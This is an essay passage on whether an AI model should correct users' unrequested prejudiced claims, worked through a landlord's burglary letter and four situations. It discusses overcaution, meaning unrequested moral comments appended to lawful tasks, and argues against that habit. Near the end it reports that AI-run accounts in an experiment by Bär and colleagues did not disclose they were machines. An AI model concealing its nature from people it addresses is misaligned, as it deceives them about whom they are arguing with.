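### Should a model correct a user who has not asked?

Suppose the landlord user accepts the offer and asks for a letter to the council about burglaries. The letter does not need to mention immigrants. Should the model add that people have often falsely blamed newcomers for crime, or that it is wrong to judge a whole group?

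The case against adding the remark starts with the user's autonomy. The user has asked for a lawful letter, and a history lesson would not improve it. The remark may also tell an adult something they already know. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to letting people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. A user who expects a moral comment after every careless sentence may stop discussing difficult subjects with the model. User ratings also support leaving the remark out, since people seldom prefer ethical refusals.

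Correcting users also raises a concern about political neutrality, because a company whose model gives the same correction to millions of people has far more power over public debate than one person who corrects a neighbour. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Even accurate corrections can be partisan if the model challenges exaggerations about immigrants but ignores exaggerations about the police. Ethical corrections may also assume values that users in other countries do not share.

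One argument against staying silent is that users may take a neutral reply as approval, as Kim and colleagues warned in their work on ProsocialDialog. The landlord claimed that the town was safe until immigrants came, and a cheerful offer to write the letter might seem to accept this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update to the Model Spec that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, so a commitment to autonomy does not require a model to accept whatever a user asserts. Acting on a false belief may also keep users from getting what they want. For example, the break-ins will continue if the council looks for immigrant burglars and the burglars are local.

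A correction can also protect the people accused, who are not in the conversation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes OpenAI's value of care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected. In the landlord case, those affected include the families as well as the user.

Defenders of autonomy can reply that helping with a task does not endorse everything the user believes, just as a solicitor can write a client's letter without sharing the client's politics. Defenders of correction can answer that people's authority over their own lives does not extend to other people's housing. That argument is a good reason to refuse the discriminatory post, but a weaker reason to comment on the burglary letter, which takes nothing from anyone.

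Harm to others cannot be the whole test, because OpenAI wants the model to help with the tobacco plan without comment, even though cigarettes harm people other than the company's founder. One difference is that the tobacco plan is for a lawful business selling to adults, while the landlord post is meant to get other people to deny homes to families because of their origin. This distinction is imperfect, since addiction makes the customers' choice to smoke less free.

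A common compromise is to correct factual errors and leave value judgements to the user. Crime figures can test the claim about the town's safety, so the model can correct it if it is wrong. The question of how many immigrants a country should admit can be left to the user, since figures alone cannot settle it. But someone still has to choose which facts to mention, and refusing the landlord post rests on a value judgement, whatever the crime figures show.

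A more workable rule is to correct a claim when the model's answer would otherwise repeat it, depend on it or appear to confirm it, whatever the user's politics. Under this rule, the model need not add historical background to a letter that only reports burglaries. If the user wants the letter to say that immigrants committed them, the model should ask for evidence and leave the accusation out if there is none. When the model refuses, it should briefly give the moral reason, because the user is entitled to know it.

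This rule would leave some prejudices unchallenged, which is a real loss, but an unrequested remark might not have changed them. The people who gave up conspiracy theories after talking to a model had agreed to discuss them and received several rounds of detailed evidence.

### Applying the arguments to the four situations

When a user states a prejudice without asking for anything, the model has no task to get on with, so any relevant reply will address the claim. For "You can't trust Muslims", it might write:

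> I don't think that's true of Muslims as a group. Did something happen with someone you know?

This makes the disagreement clear, which addresses the concern about silence. It also leaves the user free to explain, drop the subject or ask for evidence. A paragraph on the history of Islamophobia would be premature, because the user has not yet said whether they are thinking of a news story or a quarrel with a colleague.

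A request for discriminatory text gives the model a stronger reason to raise ethics. Defenders of autonomy can accept the refusal because the user remains free to write the post alone. The sentence about families losing a home explains the refusal, so further moral advice would add little. If the user instead asks for an article arguing that the country should admit fewer immigrants, the model can write it without a rebuttal, but it should not invent crime figures or use language that demeans immigrants.

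When a user sincerely asks a question such as whether immigrants commit more crime than other residents, giving the facts largely respects both the user's request and the people concerned. The model should report the figures, even if they are unwelcome, along with any context needed to interpret them, such as age differences between the groups. A closing reminder not to be prejudiced would insult someone who only wanted to check a rumour, and would protect immigrants no more than the accurate answer already does.

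The disagreement is sharpest when an operator uses a model to answer a stranger's post. The stranger has not chosen to talk to a chatbot, and a campaign that sends thousands of corrections could distort a public debate even if every reply were accurate. But the people under attack and undecided readers may see the post, so leaving it unanswered can do harm that it would not do in a private chat. A short factual reply to a specific false claim is easier to defend here than a judgement on the writer's character. The account should also say that a machine wrote the reply, so that the stranger can decide whether to spend time arguing with it. The accounts in the experiment by Bär and colleagues did not say this.
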